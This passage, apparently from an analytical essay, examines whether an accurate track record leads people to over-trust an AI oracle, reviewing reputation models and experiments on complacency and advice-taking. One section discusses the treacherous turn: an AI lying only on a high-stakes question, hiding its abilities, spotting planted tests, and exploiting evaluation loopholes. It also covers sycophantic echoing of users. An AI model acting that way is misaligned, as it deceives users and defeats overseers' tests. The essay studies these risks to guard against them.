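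Such a firm can earn more from a reputation for honesty than from a reputation for always providing high quality. In the paper's example, high quality is profitable only when costs are low. If costs are low 60% of the time, a firm known for always providing high quality may earn as little as 0.2 per sale on average, because it must provide high quality even at a loss. A firm known for keeping its word can announce low quality when costs are high and earn close to 0.6.

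Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a firm can count on that higher payoff. The firm must be patient, customers must be able to see whether it kept its word, and they must be slightly unsure which actions are open to it on a given day, as when a contractor may fall ill. Without this last condition, customers might take a promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist, and an honest firm might then avoid making the promise. If honest firms sometimes have no choice except high quality, they will sometimes promise it, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of opportunism. Each time customers doubt the firm and it keeps its word, their belief in its honesty rises, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

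The theorem gives a lower bound on what the firm can earn. It doesn't prove that an opportunist will stay honest, and it concerns promises about the firm's own actions, whereas an oracle reports facts. Jung's *paradox of credibility* even argues that a sender's concern for its credibility can make its signals less truthful. Still, the firm in this model profits from being believed when it tells the truth, unlike Sobel's enemy.

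Patience makes a sender safer only if the sender profits from honest answers. Suppose a company earns 10 from each honest answer that its customers believe, and could earn an extra 100 on one answer by lying, but would then lose its future business. At a discount factor of 0.9, that future business is worth 90, so the company lies. At 0.95 it is worth 190, so the company stays honest. An enemy that gains only from false answers has no honest business to protect, and greater patience lets it wait longer for a better opportunity to lie. Patience also stops protecting customers when the company knows that its business is about to close.

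Models like these usually include at least one type of player whose behaviour is fixed, such as a firm that always provides high quality. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) drops this assumption, so every type is tempted to break its word. That seems more realistic for human advisers, but a fixed type may describe an AI better, since a program could report its best estimate without considering what it would gain from doing so.

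### How people respond to a liar who waits

The readers in these models know how common enemies are and reason about them perfectly. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested people in a game of this kind. Their 2016 draft gives the rules. Each receiver met the same sender for twenty periods, one of which counted more than the others. In every period the sender reported on a fact, the receiver acted on their belief about it, and then the receiver learned whether the report was true. Some senders were machines that always told the truth. The others were human participants who did better when the receiver made wrong decisions.

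About a quarter of the time, the human senders told the truth in every period before the important one and then lied. This strategy earned them more on average than the others they used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution in the important period, although they had good reason to expect a lie then. The standard equilibrium did not predict these results, but Ettinger and Jehiel could account for them by assuming that three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely.

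A receiver who reasons coarsely might assume that liars lie at some steady rate. Someone who lies half the time would give ten true reports in a row about once in a thousand tries, so after ten true reports this receiver becomes almost certain that the sender is truthful. The calculation is correct for that kind of liar, but it doesn't apply to one who is waiting for the important period and tells the truth every time until then.

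This is good evidence that a truthful record can help a liar more than it should, even when receivers know in advance that some senders are hostile and which period matters most. Users of an AI system usually know neither. But receivers in the game could not look anything up, and the liars were people, so it does not show how people respond when they can check or when the source is a machine.

### The treacherous turn

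Nick Bostrom applied the same logic to artificial intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would change it or shut it down if it misbehaved. Once it is too strong for them to stop, that reason disappears and it turns on them. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn and concluded that good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of good aims. His AI waits until it is powerful, while Sobel's enemy waits until the stakes are high, but in both cases the early record looks the same as that of an agent with good aims.

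A deceiver can also conceal what it knows. Bils and colleagues model a spy who may have a secret source of information and holds back from using it, so that the target thinks the spy is ignorant and acts more openly. An AI that hid its abilities would be building a false record of weakness, and counting its correct answers would not reveal that the record was false.

An AI that only answers questions would behave this way only if it gained something from the reader's false belief. If it has no stake in what readers do with its answers, it gains nothing by lying or waiting, and both its options in the two-question case are worth zero. Supporters of oracles hope to build such an AI. But developers train current systems on examples and rewards instead of writing their goals down, so they can't be sure which goals result. A system rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to give them false answers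 that they like. This goal wouldn't normally produce a long deception, though, because flattering answers are rewarded on every question. The false ones would spoil the system's record along the way, provided that someone was checking.

The AI must also care about later questions. A hostile answerer that cared only about the present one would take the 10 in the two-question case, and the reader would catch it before the stakes rose. Short-sightedness is therefore a safety feature, but erasing an oracle's memory after every question doesn't ensure it. A system could follow the rule "answer correctly unless this question is worth a great deal" without remembering any previous conversation, and its record would look just like a patient liar's. The danger depends on whether training produced such a rule, and there is no obvious reason why training an oracle only to give the best answer to each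 question would do so.

Finally, the AI must be able to recognise the decisive question. Users often make this easy by explaining what they intend to do with the answer. But a system that receives only text can't confirm that the explanation is true, and its developers can write questions that only sound decisive. If nine of every ten such questions are tests, an AI that can't tell them apart and lies on the first one has a nine in ten chance of lying to a tester. The testers need to know the right answer, and the tests need to be convincing, because an AI that could spot them would tell the truth on all of them and add to its good record.

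Each of these requirements seems doubtful for a system that only answers questions, and all three together are less likely still. They are much easier to meet if the liar is a person who controls the system. A company, a government or an intruder could have a motive, a plan and a good idea of which question to choose, and could leave the answers alone for years before changing one when it mattered. The AI itself could have no goals. A counterfactual oracle would not protect against this, because its design does not change its owner's motives.

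## Experiments on how closely people check a reliable machine

A careful reader stops checking once an error becomes too unlikely to justify the effort. Psychologists have studied what people actually do, mostly by putting volunteers at a simulated flight deck with an automated assistant that sometimes fails. Some varied how reliable the machine was, which tests the effect of its record. Others compared people who had a reliable machine with people who had none, and arranged for the machine to give some wrong advice. The second design can show whether people follow the wrong advice, but not whether they do so because of the machine's good record.

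### Watching for failures

The claim that a machine's good performance makes people complacent rests largely on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those. The share that the routine caught stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

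After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. The experimenters varied the routine's record, but the comparison they reported was between steady and changing reliability, not between high and low reliability. People seem to check a machine less closely when its reliability stays the same than when it visibly rises and falls.

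Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability, which had a large effect on busy people, made no difference. Someone testing an oracle resembles the people who only watched the gauges, while someone who wants an answer to finish a job resembles the busy ones. Tests of an AI by people whose only task is to find its mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how many mistakes its ordinary users will find.

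Later experiments varied reliability more directly. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots a similar simulation with three reliability conditions and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, reported two studies in which participants flew by hand while watching several displays for failures. At levels of reliability that the researchers considered realistic for modern equipment, people monitored very poorly, and they did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were harder to monitor.

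One part of Bailey and Scerbo's work has nearly the structure of a decisive test. Besides the routine failures, they tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions, after a long stretch in which everything had worked. Such a failure gives people no earlier mistake to learn from, though the experimenters did not time it to do harm.

Bailey and Scerbo also measured trust, which rose with reliability, and monitoring fell as trust rose. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a 2004 dissertation that appears to describe the same two studies, Bailey adds that operators who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall. This fits the idea that a good record reduces monitoring by raising trust, but it doesn't prove it, because reliability may raise trust and lower monitoring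 separately.

In all experiments of this type, a more reliable machine also fails less often, and people find rare events harder to spot whether or not a machine is helping them. Some of the decline in detection could therefore come from the rarity of the failures rather than from any belief about the machine. Experimenters who varied reliability have found that people detect more failures when the machine is worse, but still fewer than when they monitor by hand. This suggests that using a machine at all reduces detection, and that making the machine more reliable reduces it further.

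Low detection, like adopting a reliable machine's rare error, may also be a sensible policy. To show that people check too little, a researcher would have to work out how much checking the task deserved and compare that with how much people did. These experiments show only that people check a reliable machine less, which is still enough for a false answer to get through.

### Following advice against the instruments

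Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied something closer to a machine that answers questions, because their automated aid made recommendations as well as monitoring the system. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, one group with the aid and the other with only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect.

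The group without the aid did better on the monitoring task. People with the aid made both kinds of error described earlier. They missed events that it failed to mention, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other instruments contradicted those recommendations. The experimenters had told participants that the other instruments were always right, so participants could have found the correct answer by glancing elsewhere on the same screen. Under the checking threshold, a check that takes so little effort is worth making after almost any record.

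A companion study, *Automation*, compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid missed some events more often than people without it. The aid, rather than the rarity of the events, explains this difference, because the events were equally rare for both groups. But the aid also modestly improved performance on all the events where it made no error, and an account of automation bias that leaves this out makes aids look worse than they are. Whether people do better overall with an aid depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

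Neither experiment varied the aid's reliability. A participant may have followed the bad advice because the aid had been right before, or because the experimenters had supplied it and it seemed rude or pointless to ignore. A group with an unreliable aid would have helped separate these explanations. If its members had followed bad advice just as often, a good record would have made little difference.

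### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this work and argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one and people shift their attention to whatever seems to need it more. A machine that has been working well seems to need it least. Automation bias then appears in their decisions, when they act on what the machine told them without having attended to contrary evidence. In their model, the strength of these effects depends on the person, the situation and the machine together.

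People can accept a machine's wrong advice for three reasons. They may check only some of the relevant information, or none. They may read the information that contradicts the machine and decide that it matters less. Or they may look at that information without taking it in, as when a driver looks straight at a cyclist and pulls out anyway. More checking helps mainly in the first case. A researcher who only counts how often people look up the information would record people in the third case as careful.

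The account explains why people in the 1993 experiment did so well when they had nothing to attend to except the machine. But it lets personal, situational and technical factors all interact, so it can fit most results. It therefore doesn't predict how much worse people will check a system that is right 99% of the time than one that is right 95% of the time.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts as well as novices show both effects, and neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful removes them. Professionals may therefore be vulnerable too, and a warning printed under an AI's answers may not help much.

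### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

People could in principle make worse decisions with a better machine if they check it less. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, presents a simple model of how this could happen and tests it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good or bad. A machine gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. For a good candidate, the probability density of the score is *a*·*s*^(*a*−1), which puts more weight on high scores as *a* increases. For a bad candidate it is the mirror image, *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). The parameter *a* measures the machine's precision. When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the machine is useless. As *a* grows without limit, the score becomes a perfect signal of whether the candidate is good or bad.

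If a share *p* of candidates are good, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good:

*s*^(*a*−1)·*p* ÷ [*s*^(*a*−1)·*p* + (1−*s*)^(*a*−1)·(1−*p*)].

The recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision. They can follow the machine without effort, or make an effort that reduces their payoff by *C* and be certain of deciding correctly. *C* is less than one half. So they make the effort only if the chance that the machine is misleading them is greater than *C*. This is the same rule as the checking threshold, with the loss from a wrong decision set at 1.

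A more precise machine makes each score more informative, which reduces errors, but it also produces more scores that are convincing enough for the recruiter to accept without effort, which increases errors. Dell'Acqua shows that joint accuracy is perfect at both extremes, because the recruiter always makes the effort when the machine is useless and never needs to when it is perfect. In between, the recruiter accepts some convincing scores that are wrong, so Dell'Acqua describes joint accuracy as U-shaped in the machine's precision.

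The table shows how deep the dip is, assuming that half the candidates are good and that effort reduces the payoff by a fifth of the value of a correct decision.

| Machine's accuracy on its own | Decisions the recruiter leaves to the machine | Wrong decisions by the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 65% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 55% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.4% |

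When the machine's accuracy improves from 65% to 80%, the errors of the pair nearly triple. The recruiter's choice is still reasonable, because they accept a few more errors in exchange for much less work. They had to make the effort on 89% of candidates with the 65% machine, but on only 45% with the 80% machine. After subtracting that effort, their average payoff rises from 0.81 to 0.87, and it keeps rising to 0.99 with the 99% machine. An employer who bears the errors but not the effort would see the trade differently, and so would a patient whose doctor made it.

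The model also implies that a recruiter who underrates the machine will decide more accurately, because they will make an effort that a better-informed recruiter would skip. This result and the U-shaped curve both depend on the assumption that effort always yields the right answer. Dell'Acqua says he made this assumption for simplicity, and that if effort could fail, the curve would look like a J instead. A person with a useless machine would then make some mistakes, and with a good enough machine they would be much more accurate. Fallible effort also removes the advantage of underrating the machine, since a recruiter who overrides it can then replace a right answer with a wrong one.

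### The recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform. They charged $40.25 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants for a software job to call for an interview, and was told to consider only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

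He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect aid, an aid that was right about 85% of the time, an aid that was right about 75% of the time, or no aid. Both imperfect aids were algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment. In the instructions, he told recruiters how accurate their aid had been and that the imperfect ones made their mistakes on close calls. Recruiters judged the first 4 applications alone and the next 8 with the aid, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, and the results come from those. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

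The table adds the estimated effect of each aid to the average for recruiters who had none.

| | No aid | 75% aid | 85% aid | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

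The headline finding is that recruiters with the 75% aid outperformed those with the 85% aid, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the score that also counts how confident recruiters were, the difference is 0.21 points out of 10 and borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and early accuracy). The better aid did not produce better decisions, which is surprising, but the claim that it produced worse ones is unproven.

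The time figures are firmer but don't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% aid spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no aid, while those with the 75% aid spent ten seconds longer than either group. So the difference came more from the poorer aid making people take longer than from the better aid making them less attentive. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ reliably between the two imperfect aids.

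Recruiters using the 85% aid were right on 74% of applications, but would have been right on 85% if they had always followed it. Dell'Acqua doesn't say how often they followed right and wrong recommendations separately. If the aid was right on 85% of the scored applications, his figures imply that they followed about 78% of its right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. Rejecting good advice lowered their accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and accepting bad advice lowered it by about 7.

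By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% aid would have followed 69% of its right recommendations and only about 5% of its wrong ones, compared with about half of the wrong ones for the more accurate aid. But 5% looks too low, since recruiters working unaided misjudged more than a quarter of candidates. The estimate may be off because the accuracy rates are rounded and because following an aid may have meant something slightly different for each group. The better record probably led recruiters to adopt more wrong answers, since they adopted much more of the better aid's advice in total, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

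Recruiters with the perfect aid also overrode it about 15% of the time, after reading that it had been right in more than 99% of cases, and they were wrong every time they did. The model does not account for this, because it assumes that recruiters believe the announced accuracy. Many people seem to rely partly on their own judgement even when they have every reason to believe a machine. That habit would occasionally protect them from a rare deliberate lie, but it would also lead them to reject many right answers.

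Dell'Acqua also tried to estimate how following the advice affected accuracy. He compared recruiters given one imperfect aid with those given the other, and used the random assignment to predict how often each recruiter would follow the advice. Following it more often appeared to reduce the confidence-weighted score by about 1.1 points, though the estimate was only weakly significant. This method works only if the assignment affected accuracy solely through how often recruiters followed the advice. That is hard to accept, because the assignment also changed which recommendations they saw.

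He attributes most of the benefit of the 75% aid to experienced recruiters, who gained 0.29 points from it, against 0.12 for the less experienced. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true gains may not differ. With the 85% aid, experienced and inexperienced recruiters gained about the same, 0.06 and 0.07 points. The extra time people spent with the 75% aid fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first 16 applications to about 8 in the last 16, but their accuracy did not fall. People may have become more efficient, or the effort that a poor record prompts may fade.

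### Being told about a record and seeing one

The recruiters learned about their aid's accuracy mostly from the instructions, since eight practice rounds couldn't have taught them much. An aid that is right 85% of the time makes no errors in eight recommendations about 27% of the time, and one that is right 75% of the time about 10% of the time, so many recruiters with different aids would have seen similar results. The experiment tests how people respond to an announced accuracy figure, while an oracle's user usually forms an impression from answers that they check or fail to check.

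Telling people how accurate a machine is will likely affect them differently from letting them judge its accuracy through use. An announced figure of 85% stays the same however little they check, but their own estimate can rise as they accept answers without checking them. The monitoring experiments are better on this point because participants saw the machine at work for an hour or more, though that is still short compared with months of daily use.

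Announced accuracy figures usually come from tests. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish between test settings and real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A published accuracy rate could therefore match the test results and still be a poor guide to the answers that users get. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not face this problem, because the same algorithms produced both the figures and the advice.

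### Keeping people alert

Several of these experiments suggest remedies. The simplest is to remove the competing work, since people who only had to monitor the machine caught failures whatever its record. An organisation could have one person do nothing but check an AI's answers. This is expensive, and people who can't judge the answers will not catch many errors however much time they have.

Letting people see the machine fail is a more practical idea. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to failures of an automated diagnostic aid before they worked with it, and those trainees later checked more of its advice. Related experiments found that an aid's failures affected people more than periods of good performance did. This is useful because a few memorable errors could offset a long good record, but it also means that an honest system with a few conspicuous failures may lose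 more trust than it deserves.

Dell'Acqua proposes that organisations might sometimes prefer a less accurate AI, or one customised to keep its users engaged, and suggests that stronger incentives might also help. His own results show that the less accurate AI is a poor choice for most purposes, because lowering the AI's accuracy by ten points raised the team's by one point at best. The gap between 74% and 85% came mainly from recruiters overruling good advice, so showing them which recommendations to doubt would have helped more than making them doubt everything. Telling them that the mistakes fell on close calls was an attempt to do this, but it evidently wasn't enough.

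All of these remedies prepare people for unintentional errors. The simulated routines failed on the experimenters' schedule, and the recruiters' algorithms failed on borderline candidates, where a person who had learned the pattern could check more closely. People who see failures during training learn what the machine's ordinary mistakes look like. A strategic source would avoid such mistakes until the question that mattered, and would have no reason to make its false answer look like one.

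A supervisor could instead plant false answers at random among the true ones and penalise readers who adopt them. The reader in the earlier example faced a $5 check, a $200 loss and a 1% chance of error, and so stopped checking ordinary questions. If the supervisor plants a false answer in one question out of twenty and charges the reader $200 for each one they adopt, checking becomes worthwhile on every question. Since the reader can't tell planted false answers from a strategic source's lies, the same checks would also catch those lies, provided that checking can reveal them.

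On an ordinary question, the reader would now spend $5 on a check that saves an expected $2 of real losses. An organisation worried only about honest mistakes would do better to let its staff stop checking.

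## Experiments on how past accuracy changes the weight given to advice

Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the 85%-accurate aid on 74% of applications, but they would have made many of those decisions the same way without it. To separate influence from agreement, psychologists who study advice have a participant, known as the judge, give an answer, see an adviser's answer, and then give a final one. The shift between the judge's two answers measures how much the advice influenced the judge.

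When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, define as

weight of advice = (initial answer − final answer) ÷ (initial answer − advice).

If a judge estimates 40%, the adviser says 80% and the judge settles on 50%, the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely. When judges choose among several options, researchers count how often those who initially disagreed with the adviser switched to the adviser's answer.

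People usually adjust their estimates toward an advisor's less than they should. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this *egocentric discounting*, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in the field. Averaging the two estimates usually works better, because the errors partly cancel out. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, suggests that discounting may still be sensible. People in these experiments would earn more by giving advice more weight, but outside the laboratory being too trusting can have very bad results. Discounting an unfamiliar oracle's answers gives a reader some protection against the false ones, and a good record might weaken that protection.

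### How advisers earn a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that an adviser can easily lose a good reputation. Later experiments tested whether the same holds for machines.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments that varied both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants revised a prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with what participants observed. A maker's published accuracy rate may therefore lose some of its influence once people have used the model themselves.

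Ahn and colleagues tested what happens when people can see a model's record of accuracy build up. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether each couple would want a second date. They then saw the predictions of a model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some learned the true outcome after each revision, while others never did.

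In both experiments, people who learned the outcomes gave the model's advice roughly 0.3 standard deviations more weight. Explanations of how the model reached its predictions had no reliable effect. When an adviser is mostly right, feedback on outcomes gives people good reason to rely on it more, even though such feedback is often recommended as a way to reduce over-reliance.

The extra trust improved accuracy only slightly, and the gain was statistically significant in just one of the two experiments. Feedback seems to have made people overreact in both directions. The share of revisions that went past the model's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the model and then found that their first guess had been better trusted it much less on later couples and often moved away from its advice.

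### Judging an adviser without feedback

Most people who ask an AI a question don't find out afterwards whether the answer was right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people who get no feedback use their own confidence to judge an adviser, so agreement raises their trust more when they are sure of their answer than when they are guessing.

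Judging an adviser by how often they agree with the judge is reasonable when the judge is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge's first answer is 90% likely to be right. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with the judge 82% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree 58% of the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser is the more accurate one by 1.4, almost as much as the 1.5 from learning that the adviser was right. If the judge is only guessing, both advisers agree half the time, so agreement doesn't help tell them apart.

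The method depends on the judge and the adviser making separate mistakes. If they share a misconception, the adviser's wrong answer will make it seem more reliable. Ahn and colleagues cite Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback on a model's performance judge its overall reliability by how much it agrees with them. An AI that echoed its users' opinions could therefore build a good reputation without being accurate.

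This kind of record is also flawed because it covers only questions whose answers the reader already knew. The decisive question is likely to be one on which the reader has no firm opinion. A false answer to it would not contradict anything the reader believes, so it would not harm the adviser's reputation.

### What a few confident errors do

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked participants' trust over 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, an AI answered a question and stated how confident it was. The participant decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers, and the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

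The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. It reported a confidence between 45% and 85% for its right answers and between 20% and 55% for its wrong ones, so a participant who learned the pattern could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. One group saw 60 such answers. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more like the first ten.

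The confident errors misled the second group, because the pattern they had learned gave them good reason to believe such answers. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents a round, while the first group earned 5.2. A third group saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell by much less than the second group's, but they earned only 4.2 cents a round.

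A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Total earned from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | $1.18 |

Bets fell with the first few errors, levelled off, and had barely recovered by the last 20 rounds. The drop after a single error was about half a cent and could be due to chance (p = 0.24). A small drop is understandable because the AI was already wrong on 30% of its answers, so one more mistake was not much of a surprise. An error from an AI with a perfect record should lower bets more, but the experiment did not test that.

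The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet shows that they had become less sure they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It doesn't directly show that they would adopt fewer of its answers.

### Errors that nobody finds

Trust fell in this game because participants learned the correct answer seconds after every bet. Without that feedback, the AI's confidence would have made its five errors look like its best answers.

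Outside the laboratory, some errors are much easier to discover than others. Suppose an AI is equally unreliable at writing spreadsheet formulas and giving tax advice. A bad formula usually produces an obviously wrong number within a minute, but a bad deduction comes to light only if the tax office audits the return, perhaps years later. The user will learn to distrust the AI on formulas, where mistakes do little harm, but keep trusting it on tax, where they are expensive. A deceiver would therefore do better to mislead the user on questions where errors are hard to discover.

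Even when a lie is exposed, the loss of trust comes too late for a reader who has already acted on the answer.

The same sensitivity to errors is harmful when the source is honest. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that when doctors' trust in a diagnostic AI was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times.

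### Slow learning from a long record

Two experiments designed with language models in mind suggest that people respond to an AI's record of accuracy less than the numbers justify. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated multipurpose assistant on three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, learned the correct answer, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

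Their reports moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' theorem required. Suppose a person starts out thinking that an AI is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. Twenty correct answers in a row should raise the figure to 87%. If the person's belief moved only half as far, it would reach about 73%. Both deceptive and honest sources would therefore need a longer record to gain that person's trust.

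The average combines two different reactions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports did not change at all after feedback. Reports that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayesian updating would have moved them. The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people respond to feedback, because it leaves out the reports that did not change. However, some people may have left a report unchanged because they rounded away a small change.

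People changed their reports more often when the outcome was further from what they expected. Those who already rated the AI highly changed theirs less often, even when the outcomes were equally surprising. Some participants never changed their report in 30 rounds. Their estimates at the end of a task were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 for everyone else.

The second experiment, from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants first saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, including one, three or five failures. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

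At those rewards, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Like the other results, though, it suggests that people respond to accuracy in the right direction but too weakly.

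These results are evidence against the simplest fear, that a few good answers make people believe anything. They are less reassuring about a source that builds up a good record in order to mislead people later, because the Bayesian benchmark in these experiments concerns accuracy. Twenty correct answers justify a good deal of confidence in a source's competence but almost none in its motives. A person whose confidence in its competence grows at half the rate it should may therefore still be far too confident in its motives.

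### From trust to wrong answers

Srinivasan and Thomason measured most directly whether trust leads people to accept false answers. On each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. The simulated AI was right on 71% of the problems, or on 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

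When the doctors' trust was high, they gave up their own diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 26% of the cases where they could have done so, compared with 8% when it was lower. Across the experiments, the higher the trust rating after one problem, the more often people switched to the AI's answer on the next, whether that answer was right or wrong.

The researchers didn't assign trust at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a set of cases might both rate the AI highly and defer to it more often. The correlations, which reached 0.95, were also calculated from averages for each trust rating, and averages usually correlate much more strongly than individual decisions do.

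The AI's record accounted for only part of people's trust in it. Srinivasan and Thomason predicted trust ratings from what had happened so far in each session. The AI's accuracy on the last five problems had a correlation of 0.35 with trust, and their best model reached 0.51. Temperament probably explains some of the rest. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing it do anything, and each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an estimate about 8 points higher.

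### Does trust spread to other subjects?

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads from one subject to another. They mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions in the other. More than half of the drop carried over, but participants still partly distinguished between the subjects.

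Richardson and colleagues found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms (cited in Biswas et al.).

In the three-task experiment, trust carried over between tasks in both directions. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, though the tasks had little in common. Part of that link could come from some people giving high estimates in every task. But the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's opening estimates in the next, and personality can't explain that because the order of the tasks varied.

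The effect on behaviour is probably modest. By these estimates, if one user finishes a first task rating the AI 85% accurate and another rates it 45%, the first would begin the next task with a rating about 12 points higher. If the second user would let the AI answer half the time, the first would do so about 55% of the time. Both would then correct their ratings as they received feedback. On a subject where they receive none, they would have to rely mostly on the belief they brought from the first task.

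Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between the tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The participants were dealing with one assistant and didn't know whether all three tasks drew on the same ability, so some carry-over was reasonable. Carrying over just as much to a subject where the source had a motive to mislead would be a mistake, but no participant faced that choice.

Anthis and colleagues tested whether people consider which tasks an AI fails at, as well as how often it fails. Some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complicated. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower the bids more. The averages were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier studies they cite found that people judge a model more harshly for errors on easy tasks, so the question is open. If people mostly count errors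 and pay little attention to which tasks they occur on, they will be slow to notice that a good record covers only some kinds of question.

### Remedies that respond to trust

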